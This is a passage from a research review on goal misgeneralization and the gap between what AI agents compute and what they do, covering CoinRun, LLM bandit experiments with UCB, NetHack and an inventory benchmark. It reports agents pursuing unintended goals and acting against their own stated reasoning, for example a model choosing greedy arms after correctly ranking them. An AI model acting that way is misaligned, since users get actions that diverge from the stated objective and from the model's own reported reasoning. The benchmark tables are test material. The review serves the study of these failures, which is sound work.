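where θ is the level and V is the expected total reward. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels with the cheese elsewhere. A training method that selects high-regret levels will show it more of them. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods they tried produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing.

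These methods need a good estimate of the best possible reward. In keys and chests, a method that used the highest reward seen so far as its estimate did worse than ordinary training. A method that only replays levels it has already sampled cannot help if none of them is distinguishing. Some designers may not know which levels to add, and the reward has to be correct on those levels too.

### Separating a wrong goal from lost skill

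Langosco and colleagues give a formal definition of goal misgeneralization that compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. An "agent" in this definition is a policy that pursues some reward R. A "device" d is a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without pursuing anything. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R),$$

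$$p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d).$$

The first mixture, p_agt(τ), is the average probability that an agent pursuing a reward R would produce τ, taken over every R in a chosen set. Each reward is weighted by η_agt(R), how plausible it was beforehand. The second mixture, p_dev(τ), is the corresponding average for devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. Researchers can then rank the possible behavioural objectives by p_agt(τ | R)η_agt(R).

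A device, meaning a system that maps inputs to outputs without pursuing a goal, resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores its reward. Observing behaviour alone could not rule out that planner. Langosco and colleagues can compare whether a device or a goal better explains an agent's behaviour only because they decide in advance how agents pursue rewards and how plausible each reward and device is.

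They checked the definition on a 20 × 20 grid, where each possible reward was for reaching a particular square. They generated the paths by rule instead of training a network. Agents took the best step towards their square, with some random errors, and devices responded only to the kind of cell directly in front of them. In the results below, a smaller number means the path is more likely under that explanation.

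| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition correctly treats the second path as goal misgeneralization and the third as lost skill, though random wandering is an easy kind of lost skill to recognize. An agent that wants to reach the goal but wrongly believes the goal is still in its usual place would also follow the second path, and the calculation would give exactly the same numbers. The definition can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from incoherent behaviour, but not from a false belief that leads the agent to the same place.

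It is also hard to use outside simple settings. Langosco and colleagues say that choosing sensible prior weights over goals is difficult and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, they simply counted deaths, missed coins and completed levels instead.

Brown and Young used a more practical test of whether unfamiliar choices follow a pattern. They put agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was reached first more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Agents that had merely broken down would not be so predictable. The scores might still reflect how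 easily a network detects each object, as well as how strongly the agent tends to pursue it.

### Could the agent have pursued the intended goal?

Shah and colleagues require that the agent be capable of the intended goal, which would exclude an agent that went past the coin because it could not recognize one in an unfamiliar place. Langosco and colleagues mention this possibility in their introduction, saying an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". Their own definition does not require this capability, so it would count this agent as misgeneralizing its goal.

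Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning can get it to do that task. They call capability a "thorny" question and illustrate it with a simple assistant that books flights. The assistant scores each flight by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it involves flying at night. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which explain her past bookings equally well. It then books expensive night flights. It is still capable of booking the right flight, because changing the three weights by hand would make it do so. No choice of weights would make it minimize the number of daytime flights, because it has no feature that records them.

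A neural network has no such weights to change. Researchers could briefly train the CoinRun agent further on levels with moved coins and compare its progress with a new agent's. Fast learning would meet the provisional definition, but it would not show that the agent could already recognize the coin, since the extra training might have taught it to. The 2% result does not show this either, because it comes from agents that saw randomly placed coins during their original training.

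Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured capability by how long an episode lasted. Their trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. When the researchers paired the yellow gem with a blue line instead of the red one, some agents took much longer, a sign of lost skill. But reaching either object ended the episode, so a short episode shows only that the agent could reach the object it went to. Testing an agent that chose the gem with the red line as the only object could show whether it was also able to find the line.

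Another of Shah and colleagues' games gives better evidence that the agent had the relevant skill. An agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses it when a monster catches it, while shields protect it from monsters. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and then tested on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. It could clearly collect apples, since it had done so during training and still collected some in the test. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost as well as one trained on 200-step episodes.

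Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables. In each example, the model asked for the missing values and then answered. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. After being told, it correctly answered 8. Gopher could do the arithmetic, and its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. It may instead have misunderstood the task from the examples, although the prompt said to give the value once all the variables were known.

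### The actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues also examined the internals of the CoinRun agent, which they had trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This algorithm uses an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate value, which is the future reward the agent can expect from its current state. During training, PPO makes an action more likely if its results are better than the critic's estimate. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic.

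The researchers compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had therefore learned to associate high value with the end of the level rather than the coin.

They then made the end wall permeable, so the agent could walk through it. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that sought the states the critic valued most should have stopped there or returned after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

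The experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can diverge from its value estimates, since the actor leaves the state that the critic rates highest. This resembles a knowing-doing gap, but the critic had not learned the intended goal, so the experiment does not show that an agent represents the correct objective and ignores it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an actor might still pursue the wrong goal if its critic had learned the true values, but their experiment does not test that case.

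The critic's estimate is a prediction of reward, so it may have been high near the wall because the coin had always been there in training. That would make it closer to a false belief than to a goal. The area beyond the wall was also unfamiliar to both the actor and the critic, so their disagreement there may not extend to ordinary levels. Editing activations is a more direct way to find out which information controls the actor, and other researchers have done this with a maze agent.

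There is reason to expect the two components to differ even when both work well. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent needs to know whether the current part is defective to decide whether to accept it, but predicting future reward requires knowing how many parts are left, which does not help with that decision.

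They trained Procgen agents with separate networks for the actor and critic. The actor's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network's features did, while the critic's contained 35% more. The CoinRun agent used a shared image network, so these results cannot directly explain its behaviour at the wall.

Garcin and colleagues also found 37% more information about value in the separate actor's features, even though its training did not directly require it to predict value. They attribute this in PPO to a change in the experience the agent collected. The critic influenced training so that the agent's observations contained more information about value, and the actor's features retained roughly the same fraction of it as before. A probe could therefore find value information in an actor simply because the agent's observations contained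 it.

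## Bandit experiments in which models compute the best choice and act greedily

The game-playing agents produced only moves, so researchers had to infer each agent's goal from them. A language-model agent can also write out a calculation before it acts, which lets researchers check the calculation and the action separately and count how often they don't match. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* does this with bandit problems, which are simple enough that a formula can be used to select an action at every step. In one of its experiments, a model correctly worked out which action the formula selected about nine times in ten, but usually took a different one.

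### Bandits, regret and the UCB rule

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options, called arms after the lever on a slot machine. Each pull of an arm gives a random reward, whose average is fixed for that arm but unknown to the agent. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over a limited number of pulls. It can exploit, by pulling the arm with the highest average reward so far, or explore, by pulling another arm to learn more about it. The agent may settle on a mediocre arm if it explores too little, and it wastes pulls on poor arms if it explores too much.

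In a bandit, regret is the expected reward an agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and A_t is the arm pulled at step t, the regret after T steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^{*}-\mu_{A_t}\big).$$

If the best arm pays 1.0 on average and the agent pulls one that pays 0.6 on average, the agent's regret grows by 0.4, regardless of what that pull actually paid.

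The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, gives every arm a value and pulls the arm with the highest one:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a)=\hat{\mu}_t(a)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}.$$

Here μ̂_t(a) is the average reward the agent has received from arm a so far, N_t(a) is how often it has pulled that arm, and α sets the strength of the exploration bonus. The bonus is large for arms the agent has rarely pulled. It also grows slowly while an arm goes unused, because log t keeps rising. With α = 1 and t = 10, three arms might look like this:

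| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue | 7 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.37 |
| Green | 2 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Red | 1 | −0.20 | 1.52 | 1.32 |

A greedy agent pulls blue, the arm with the highest average reward. UCB pulls green, which has a lower average but which the agent has pulled less often. If the agent had never pulled red, the formula would divide by zero and give red an infinite value, so UCB starts by pulling every arm once.

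### The Gemma2 experiment

This experiment used Gemma2 27B, a 2024 model that is small and old by current standards. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* describes its models as small to medium-sized, says its findings should carry over to larger ones, and leaves frontier models to future research. The percentages below are therefore not estimates for current agents.

The task described a room with coloured buttons and asked the model to maximize its total reward over 50 steps. At each step, the prompt listed every earlier press and its reward. It also told the model to follow UCB by writing down the rule, computing a value for every button, and choosing a button according to those values. The researchers ran this on 64 bandits, for a total of 3,200 decisions.

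The researchers scored "knowing" by comparing the UCB values in the model's written reasoning with the true values for the same history. The reasoning counted as correct if the same arm came out on top in both. They did not require exact numbers, because the model often got logarithms and square roots wrong. They scored "doing" by the arm the model pulled. The choice was optimal if that arm had the highest UCB value of all, greedy if it had the highest value among the arms already tried, and "other" otherwise. A choice that was both optimal and greedy counted as optimal.

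| Reasoning | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

These percentages are shares of all decisions. The paper also reports that 64% of decisions with correct reasoning were greedy (58.1 divided by 90.3). Its figures for correct reasoning differ, with 87% in the main text, 89% in the appendix and 90% from adding up the table entries. The 64% is consistent with the table, since dividing by 87 would give 67%.

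The model chose the optimal arm more often when its reasoning was correct (24% of decisions) than when it was incorrect (6%). This does not show that correct reasoning caused the better choices, because some histories may make both the reasoning and the choice easier.

### What counts as a greedy choice

"Greedy" has a narrower meaning in this table than usual. Untried arms have infinite values, so one of them ranks first until the agent has tried every arm. After that, the highest-valued arm it has tried is also the highest-valued arm overall, so pulling it counts as optimal rather than greedy. The 58% therefore consists entirely of decisions in which the model pulled the highest-valued arm it had tried while at least one other arm remained untried.

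The two greedy entries add up to 65%, so an untried arm was available in at least that share of decisions. To rank the arms correctly in those cases, the model only had to notice that it had never pressed some button and give that button an infinite value. The 90% is good evidence that it could do this, but much weaker evidence that it could rank arms by UCB after trying all of them, when the answer depends on the arithmetic.

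The greedy category also does not correspond exactly to a preference for immediate reward. Suppose that red is still untried in the three-arm example. Pulling red is then optimal, pulling green is greedy, and pulling blue is "other". But blue has the highest average, so an agent interested only in its next reward might well choose it. The 10.6% in the "other" category may therefore include some choices of this kind.

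A single neglected arm can also produce a long series of failures. An agent with ten arms and 50 steps might try nine arms once each, never try the tenth, and otherwise follow UCB perfectly. Its first nine choices would count as optimal and the other 41 as greedy, for a failure rate of 82%. If it had tried the tenth arm at step ten and kept following UCB, all 50 choices would have been optimal. The neglected arm would be the best one only about one time in ten, so in most bandits the agent would lose no reward by skipping it. We can infer from a rate of 58% that the model persistently left arms untried, but not how many separate decisions went wrong or how much reward it lost.

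### Two readings of the gap

The model may value immediate reward over the total it was told to maximize, which would be a goal mismatch. Or it may be trying to follow UCB but failing to carry it out, which would be an execution failure. Under either explanation, the agent would keep choosing options it has already tried, as in the earlier example of an agent with 50 steps and an untried option.

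*LLMs are Greedy Agents* prints one of the model's responses in full. Before this response, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and none of the other buttons. It wrote down the UCB rule and estimated a value of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. Some of its arithmetic was wrong. For example, it gave green's average as 0.92 when it was 0.79. It correctly gave the other buttons infinite values and wrote, "We'll explore these later". Then it stated that green had the highest UCB value and pressed green.

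The scoring method counts this reasoning as correct because an untried button has the highest computed value. But the model concluded that green ranked first, and it pressed green. It listed the values and then compared them incorrectly. This response is therefore weak evidence that the model knew which button to press, though it had the information to work that out. The diagnosis depends heavily on how many of the other greedy choices follow the same pattern. A scorer could find out by recording which button the model names as highest, as well as the values it computes.

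The response fits both readings. A model biased toward a high-reward button might produce a poor justification for pressing it, and a model that handles infinite values badly might make the same mistake with no reward involved. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same values with neutral labels, no rewards and no history, and asking only which is largest. If it still did not choose infinity, the problem would be in how it compares values. A correct answer would mean that something about the bandit task was interfering.

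Missing knowledge of the rule is a less likely explanation. In preliminary experiments, the researchers told the model to prioritize untried buttons and explained that an infinite value is always better than a finite one. They report similar results across these prompts but give no figures. If the model had merely misunderstood UCB, these instructions should have improved its choices.

Following UCB and maximizing total reward are also not quite the same objective. With 20 arms, UCB spends 20 of its 50 steps trying each arm once. On such bandits, Gemma2 9B and 27B had lower regret than UCB after 50 steps in tests that did not require them to follow the rule. The researchers correctly call this an artifact of the short run, but the model was told that the run would last 50 steps. An agent that leaves some arms untried may therefore be disobeying an instruction to use UCB while following the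 instruction to maximize its total reward. This argument is weaker with 10 arms, where the models' regret stayed well above UCB's.

### How exploration fails

The researchers also gave the models bandits without the instruction to use UCB and measured coverage, the share of arms that an agent tries at least once. With 10 coloured buttons, Gemma2 2B tried 40%, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, the largest models reached 45%. Coverage stopped rising after about ten steps, and in a longer test it stayed flat for 100 steps, so the models were not just delaying exploration, even if their responses said they would explore later.

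Coverage also depended on how the arms were labelled. With numbers instead of colours, the 27B model's coverage rose to almost 90% with 10 arms and to 60% with 20. A stable preference for immediate reward should not depend on the labels. Numbers may make it easier to notice which arms are missing from the history, since a list that contains 0, 1 and 3 has an obvious gap. This suggests that at least part of the shortfall comes from failing to keep track of the options or to act on them, though a preference for immediate reward could explain the rest.

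Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models also had low coverage, like Gemma2. The researchers tested three sizes of Llama3, up to 70 billion parameters, and four sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion. With 20 arms, the best Llama3 model tried 65% of the arms and the best Qwen2.5 model tried 35%. Larger models did not always explore more. With 10 arms, the 7B version of Qwen2.5 covered about 10 percentage points more than the 14B version. Because these tests measured only coverage and regret, they show that other models of that generation also stopped exploring early, but not whether those models had worked out that they should continue.

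The smallest Gemma2 model had a different problem, in that it seems to have copied its context. To test this, the researchers built histories of random choices among ten arms and then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. Gemma2 2B picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time, while the 27B model did so 14% of the time and mostly picked the arm with the best reward. The researchers counted a choice as "frequent" only when a different arm in the same history had given a higher reward, so a preference for immediate reward cannot explain the 2B model's choices.

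In ordinary play the two models could easily look alike, because an agent that keeps exploiting one arm also makes that arm the most frequent in its history. The artificial histories make it possible to distinguish exploiting an arm from repeating the most frequent one. Calling both models "greedy" because of their low coverage would have hidden this difference.

The researchers then had their code pull every arm once at the start of each run and left the remaining choices to the model. This reduced regret more than any other method they tried for improving exploration. The first version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, from April 2025, reports that with this method Gemma2 27B almost closed the gap to UCB. The model could evidently use the rewards to pick a good arm, but it did not tend to collect that information on its own.

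However, forced trials do not distinguish a wrong goal from an execution failure. An agent that cares only about its next reward will also do well once someone else has tried every arm for it, because the arm that gives the highest immediate reward will often be the best arm for the rest of a short run.

### A replication with three arms

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, repeated the UCB test on a smaller scale. They mainly study an agent that answers questions about scientific papers, which they train to draft a plan before searching, to keep it from repeating useless searches. To see whether this training narrows the knowing-doing gap more generally, they compared the trained agent with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they started from, on 64 three-armed bandits with 50 steps each. The prompt gave both models the UCB formula and told them to follow it.

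The trained agent reasoned correctly in 16.5% of decisions, compared with 13.7% for the original model. When its reasoning was correct, the trained agent chose the right arm 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original model. Wang and colleagues interpret this difference as a narrower gap between knowing and doing.

Both rates of correct reasoning are lower than the one in three that random guessing would give. The models therefore failed mainly at the calculation, and only the small share of decisions with correct reasoning can show whether they acted on it. The trained agent both reasoned and acted correctly in 8.3% of all decisions, compared with 5.7% for the original model. Those decisions also came from different histories, because each model's earlier choices determined its later observations. The result is in the direction Wang and colleagues expected, but it is weak evidence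 that planning helps a model act on what it knows.

The contrast with Gemma2's 90% may partly reflect the number of arms. An agent can try three arms within a few steps, and after that it needs arithmetic to rank them. Gemma2 27B made most of its decisions while an untried arm was still available, when it only had to spot that arm. The smaller Gemma2 models also could not do the calculation reliably, so the original experiment used only the 27B model.

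### What training changes

Training can change a model's goals as well as its ability to achieve them. If a model starts to explore after a small amount of training, that does not by itself show that it already had the goal of exploring and only had trouble acting on it. The interpretation depends partly on the reward used in training.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* fine-tuned Gemma2 2B and 9B by reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning. The training credited each choice with the rewards that followed it in the run, which favoured choices that paid off later. On new bandits with 10 arms, the 2B model's coverage fell at first and began to recover only after 10,000 updates, but by 30,000 updates it had risen by 12 percentage points overall. The model also copied the most frequent arm in its history less often. In histories with up to ten repetitions, that arm's share of choices dropped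 from 70% to 35%, although it stayed high when there were many more repetitions.

Coverage could have risen because an agent that had valued only immediate reward learned to value later reward, or because an agent that already valued total reward became better at acting on it. Repetition had less influence on the 2B model's choices, which shows that at least part of its improvement was unrelated to how it valued rewards.

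The paper says that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but its table measures the gap only for the 27B model without fine-tuning. The main bandit results after training are for the 2B and 9B models, where the evidence for a narrower gap is better exploration and lower regret. This evidence is less clear for the 9B model. The main text reports lower regret after training, but the appendix notes a comparison in which the version without fine-tuning did better, and suggests that the extra exploration may not have had time to improve results.

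Adding 1 point to the reward whenever the model chose an arm it had not yet tried in that run had a stronger effect, raising coverage from 50% to 70%. This is a large bonus, since the arms' average rewards were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. It also changes the objective, because even an agent that maximizes only its next reward now has a reason to explore. The experiment shows that the model can learn to try new arms, but it doesn't explain why the model did not do so before.

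Training models to imitate UCB worked best. After training on 1.6 million of UCB's decisions, the models had regret comparable to UCB's, whether or not the examples included the written calculations. A model this small can therefore learn the skill. But under Shah and colleagues' provisional test, a model is capable of something if a *little* tuning is enough to bring it out, and these models may have learned the skill from the 1.6 million examples rather than had it beforehand.

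Some of the same paper's results point to missing knowledge instead. In tic-tac-toe, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, fine-tuning raised the 2B model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. Trained without a list of the legal moves, the model reached only 0.45. Playing the game well depends partly on knowing which squares are free.

### Training that increases exploitation

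In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that training can also make a model explore less. They trained Qwen2.5 models on five-armed bandits in 50-step runs, then tested them for 300 steps. The prompt gave the number of pulls and average reward for each arm, so the models did not have to work these out from a list. One version learned from the bandit's rewards. Another received 1 point when its choice matched UCB's and 0 otherwise. A third learned by imitating written UCB calculations.

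The results below are for the 7B model. Here, a greedy choice means pulling the arm with the highest average so far, which is the usual meaning but differs from the one in the Gemma2 table. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent never pulled the best arm again after step 50.

| Policy | Average reward, 50 steps | Average reward, 300 steps | Greedy choices, first 50 steps | Abandoned the best arm |
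|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 48.7% | 0.0% |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 0.81 | 1.01 | 78.3% | 1.6% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.4% | 7.8% |
| Trained on written UCB calculations | 0.92 | 1.05 | 83.5% | 6.2% |
| UCB itself | 0.91 | 1.04 | 83.3% | 3.1% |
| Always greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 90.0% | 25.0% |

Before training, this model was not greedy enough. It chose the best-looking arm less than half the time and earned much less than the simple greedy policy. Training made it greedier and raised its reward, but the trained model occasionally stopped choosing the best arm for the rest of a run. This happened in five of 64 test runs (7.8%), compared with two (3.1%) for UCB and none for the model before training. The difference from UCB is suggestive at most. The difference from before training is also small, but Chen and colleagues found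 other signs of the same change. After training, the model tended to choose the best arm either almost always or very rarely within a run, as a greedy policy does.

The always-greedy policy earned as much as UCB over 50 steps. Its rate of 90.0% is consistent with pulling each of the five arms once and then making 45 greedy choices. So in a short run with few arms, most of the benefit of exploring comes from trying each arm once. This partly explains why forced trials helped Gemma2 so much.

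The two papers report opposite effects of reinforcement learning on exploration, but they used different measures, and their models behaved differently before training. One measure is coverage, the number of arms an agent ever tries, and the other is the rate of greedy choices, which reflects how soon the agent settles on one arm. A model could try more arms at the start and also settle sooner. Before training, Gemma2 2B copied its history, whereas Qwen2.5 7B, when given a summary of the history, spread its choices widely.

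The model that Chen and colleagues rewarded for matching UCB shows how an exploitative rule can emerge even when the reward favours a rule that explores. In 98% of its written reasoning, it used a formula close to UCB:

$$\hat{\mu}_t(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(N_t(a)+1\big)}{N_t(a)}}.$$

The model's formula leaves the total number of steps, t, out of the bonus. With C = 0.5, the value that Chen and colleagues used for UCB, the standard bonus for an arm pulled once is 0.99 at step 50 and 1.19 at step 300. Under the model's formula, it stays at 0.42 until the agent pulls the arm again, so one unlucky reward can make the agent abandon a good arm permanently.

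Chen and colleagues attribute this to how often UCB itself chooses greedily. UCB's bonuses shrink during a run, so it eventually picks mostly the arm with the highest average. A model that does the same will usually match UCB and collect the reward without learning when UCB explores. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level for a similar reason. But the bandit model's formula was also easier to get right than UCB's. Early in training, the model wrote the correct UCB formula but miscalculated the values. Its later rule may have been a simplification that worked despite arithmetic errors, which would make this as much a problem of skill as of goals.

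In this case, the model's actions mostly matched its reasoning, but both departed from UCB. Comparing its actions only with its own calculations would show a small knowing-doing gap but not the failure to explore. The match was imperfect because the model also made numerical errors. When it departed from its own formula, it chose the arm with the highest average more than 86% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also describe a model that they trained on written UCB calculations for bandits that paid either 0 or 1, then tested on bandits with negative rewards. It often miscalculated the UCB values and then chose an arm inconsistent with them. They attribute the miscalculations to arithmetic with negative numbers, which the training examples had not included. The objective stayed the same and only the numbers changed, so lost skill explains the failure better than a new goal does.

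## Longer tasks that locate the step where knowledge is lost

In a bandit problem, researchers can calculate the right choice at every step. Most longer tasks have no formula for the right choice, and an agent can go wrong in more places. It may misread the situation, read it correctly and draw the wrong conclusion, or reach the right conclusion and do something else. To find out which happened, researchers have questioned agents separately, graded the reasons they write down, and controlled the information they receive.

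### Hazards in NetHack

The BALROG benchmark includes NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. Paglieri and colleagues wrote five questions about beginners' mistakes, such as eating rotten food, eating too much, or climbing the stairs on the first level, which ends the game immediately. They scored each model on whether its factual answer was correct, whether it concluded that a player should avoid the action, and whether it avoided the action in its own games.

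All seven models concluded, at least in part, that a player should avoid rotten food, but five of them ate it anyway. GPT-4o called it very dangerous when asked, yet often died from eating it. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both left the dungeon by the first-level stairs, but only GPT-4o had correctly answered that this ends the game. Gemini's exit therefore looks like a result of missing knowledge, unlike GPT-4o's, even though the game score is the same.

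The questions are easier than the game because they mention the hazard. During play, an agent has to notice that the food in front of it is rotten and remember the danger while choosing among dozens of possible actions. These agents also gave each action without writing any reasoning first. Deaths from overeating are harder to explain as a failure of recall, because they happened even when the prompt advised against overeating.

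The prompt told the agents to get as far as possible in the game, and Paglieri and colleagues assumed that the agents adopted this goal. An agent that cared only about relieving its hunger would have received the same scores. The models date from 2024, so the results are now useful mainly as an early example of the method.

### An oracle that sees only what the agent sees

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) graded what agents wrote during the task. Each agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Customers want about 20 units a week. A unit costs about $4 to ship by sea, which takes three weeks, or $15 by air, which takes one. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Six hidden conditions affect these costs: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight rates, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of a shipping canal. The agent sees only signs of these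 conditions, such as how long ships wait for a berth. It must write a rationale with every order.

A common way to score such a task is to compare the agent's cost with that of an oracle, a reference policy that shows how well one could do. If the oracle can see the hidden conditions, the comparison mixes two things:

$$C_{\text{agent}}-C_{\text{seeing}}=\big(C_{\text{agent}}-C_{\text{fair}}\big)+\big(C_{\text{fair}}-C_{\text{seeing}}\big).$$

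Here C_seeing is the cost of the oracle that sees everything, and C_fair is the cost of a good policy that has only the agent's observations. The last term is the extra cost due to information the agent never had, which even a flawless agent would incur. For example, ship counts drop identically in the first week of a real canal closure and in a false alarm. An oracle that sees the closure can send its next order by another route immediately. An agent that waits a week to find out will do worse, although it has neither drawn a wrong inference nor ignored a right one.

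Deb and Krishnan's oracle avoids this problem because it receives the same observations as the agent. For each hidden condition it keeps a probability b_t(x) for every possible state x, and updates it each week with Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(x)\propto Q(y_t\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(x\mid x')\,b_{t-1}(x').$$

The sum predicts this week's state from last week's probabilities, and Q is the chance of this week's reading y_t if the state is x. The oracle can calculate this exactly because the six conditions change independently of each other and of the agent's orders.

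Suppose the oracle assigns probability 1 to the canal having been in its warning state last week. From that state, the probability of a real closure is 0.5 and that of a false alarm is 0.2. If ship counts now drop, a closure and a false alarm explain the drop equally well, so the probability of a real closure is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. Next week's counts will show which one happened. To choose an order, the oracle samples about 200 possible futures from its current probabilities, tries a short list of actions in each, and picks the action with the lowest average cost.

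Deb and Krishnan turn the costs into a skill score:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{base}}-C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{base}}-C_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

C_base is the cost of a simple rule that restocks to a fixed level every week and ignores all signs of trouble. In one scenario, the cost was $9,101 for the simple rule, $6,932 for the oracle and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5, so Claude Sonnet 5's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the agent did worse than the simple rule.

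Restricting the oracle's information removes the cost of what the agent could not know. It does not separate poor inference from poor action, since an agent can misinterpret observations that the oracle interprets correctly. That is why Deb and Krishnan also need the written rationales. A second language model reads each rationale and lists the problems it says are happening that week. Detection lag is the number of weeks from the start of a problem until the agent first names it. The knowing-doing rate is

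$$\Pr(\text{demand exceeds stock in week } t \mid \text{the agent names a real problem in week } t).$$

The oracle's one remaining advantage is that it knows the true probabilities behind the hidden conditions, while the agents get only a description in words. Missing knowledge may therefore still explain part of a low skill score. But agents did better than the oracle in 33 of the 196 runs that Deb and Krishnan could score.

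### Agents that name the problem and respond badly

Four recent models each played 50 scenarios.

| Model | Problems named | Average detection lag (weeks) | Skill score | Knowing-doing rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models named most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed widely. Grok failed to beat the simple rule in 29 of the 50 scenarios, and DeepSeek failed in 22. These two named problems slightly sooner than the others, so slow detection cannot explain their costs.

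However, naming a problem reveals little about what a model believes, since it can report port congestion and be quite wrong about how long it will last. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 reported congestion in week 16 and skipped a sea order, hoping that conditions would soon ease. The port stayed congested until week 24. By week 22 the importer had been out of stock for two weeks, but the model ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way, even though the congestion it had reported was holding them up. The oracle kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared. Deb and Krishnan describe this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis, but the model also seems not to have worked out what the congestion meant for the units at sea.

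DeepSeek made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It correctly identified the closure, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units, and ordered 80 more when 117 were already in transit. The costs continued after the canal reopened, and the run ended with a skill score of −1.45.

The knowing-doing rate would miss much of DeepSeek's mistake because it counts only shortages. It also doesn't identify which decision caused a shortage, since sea orders take at least three weeks to arrive. In scenarios with long port congestion, 34–43% of the weeks in which a model had named a real problem still ended in a shortage. But all four models ran short more often in weeks when they had named a problem than in weeks when they had missed one (34% versus 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to handle. Deb and Krishnan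 do not rank the models by this measure.

They also report that GPT-5.4 never ordered an inspection in 63% of the scenarios with serious quality problems, even though it named those problems. Their own prices suggest that this was often sensible. An inspection costs 40 dollars and rescues about 70% of the defective units, which make up about 6% of a batch when quality is at its worst. A defective unit costs 15 dollars to rework and at most 20 in lost sales. For a batch of n units, the most an inspection can be expected to save is therefore

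$$0.7\times 0.06\times n\times 35=1.47n \text{ dollars}.$$

It pays for itself only in batches of 28 units or more, and customers usually want about 20 a week.

The prompt gave the agents one objective, to minimize total cost over the 26 weeks, and Deb and Krishnan assume that the agents pursued it. An agent that mainly aimed to avoid shortages would overspend on protection much as DeepSeek did. Researchers could test this by lowering the penalty for an unmet unit from 20 dollars to 5 and leaving the price of air freight at 15. An agent that minimizes cost should stop flying in stock to prevent shortages, while one that mainly aims to avoid them should continue. An agent that can't compare the two costs might also continue, so the researchers would have to ask it separately whether the penalty or the air freight is cheaper.

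### Combining facts, ignoring others and choosing the next step

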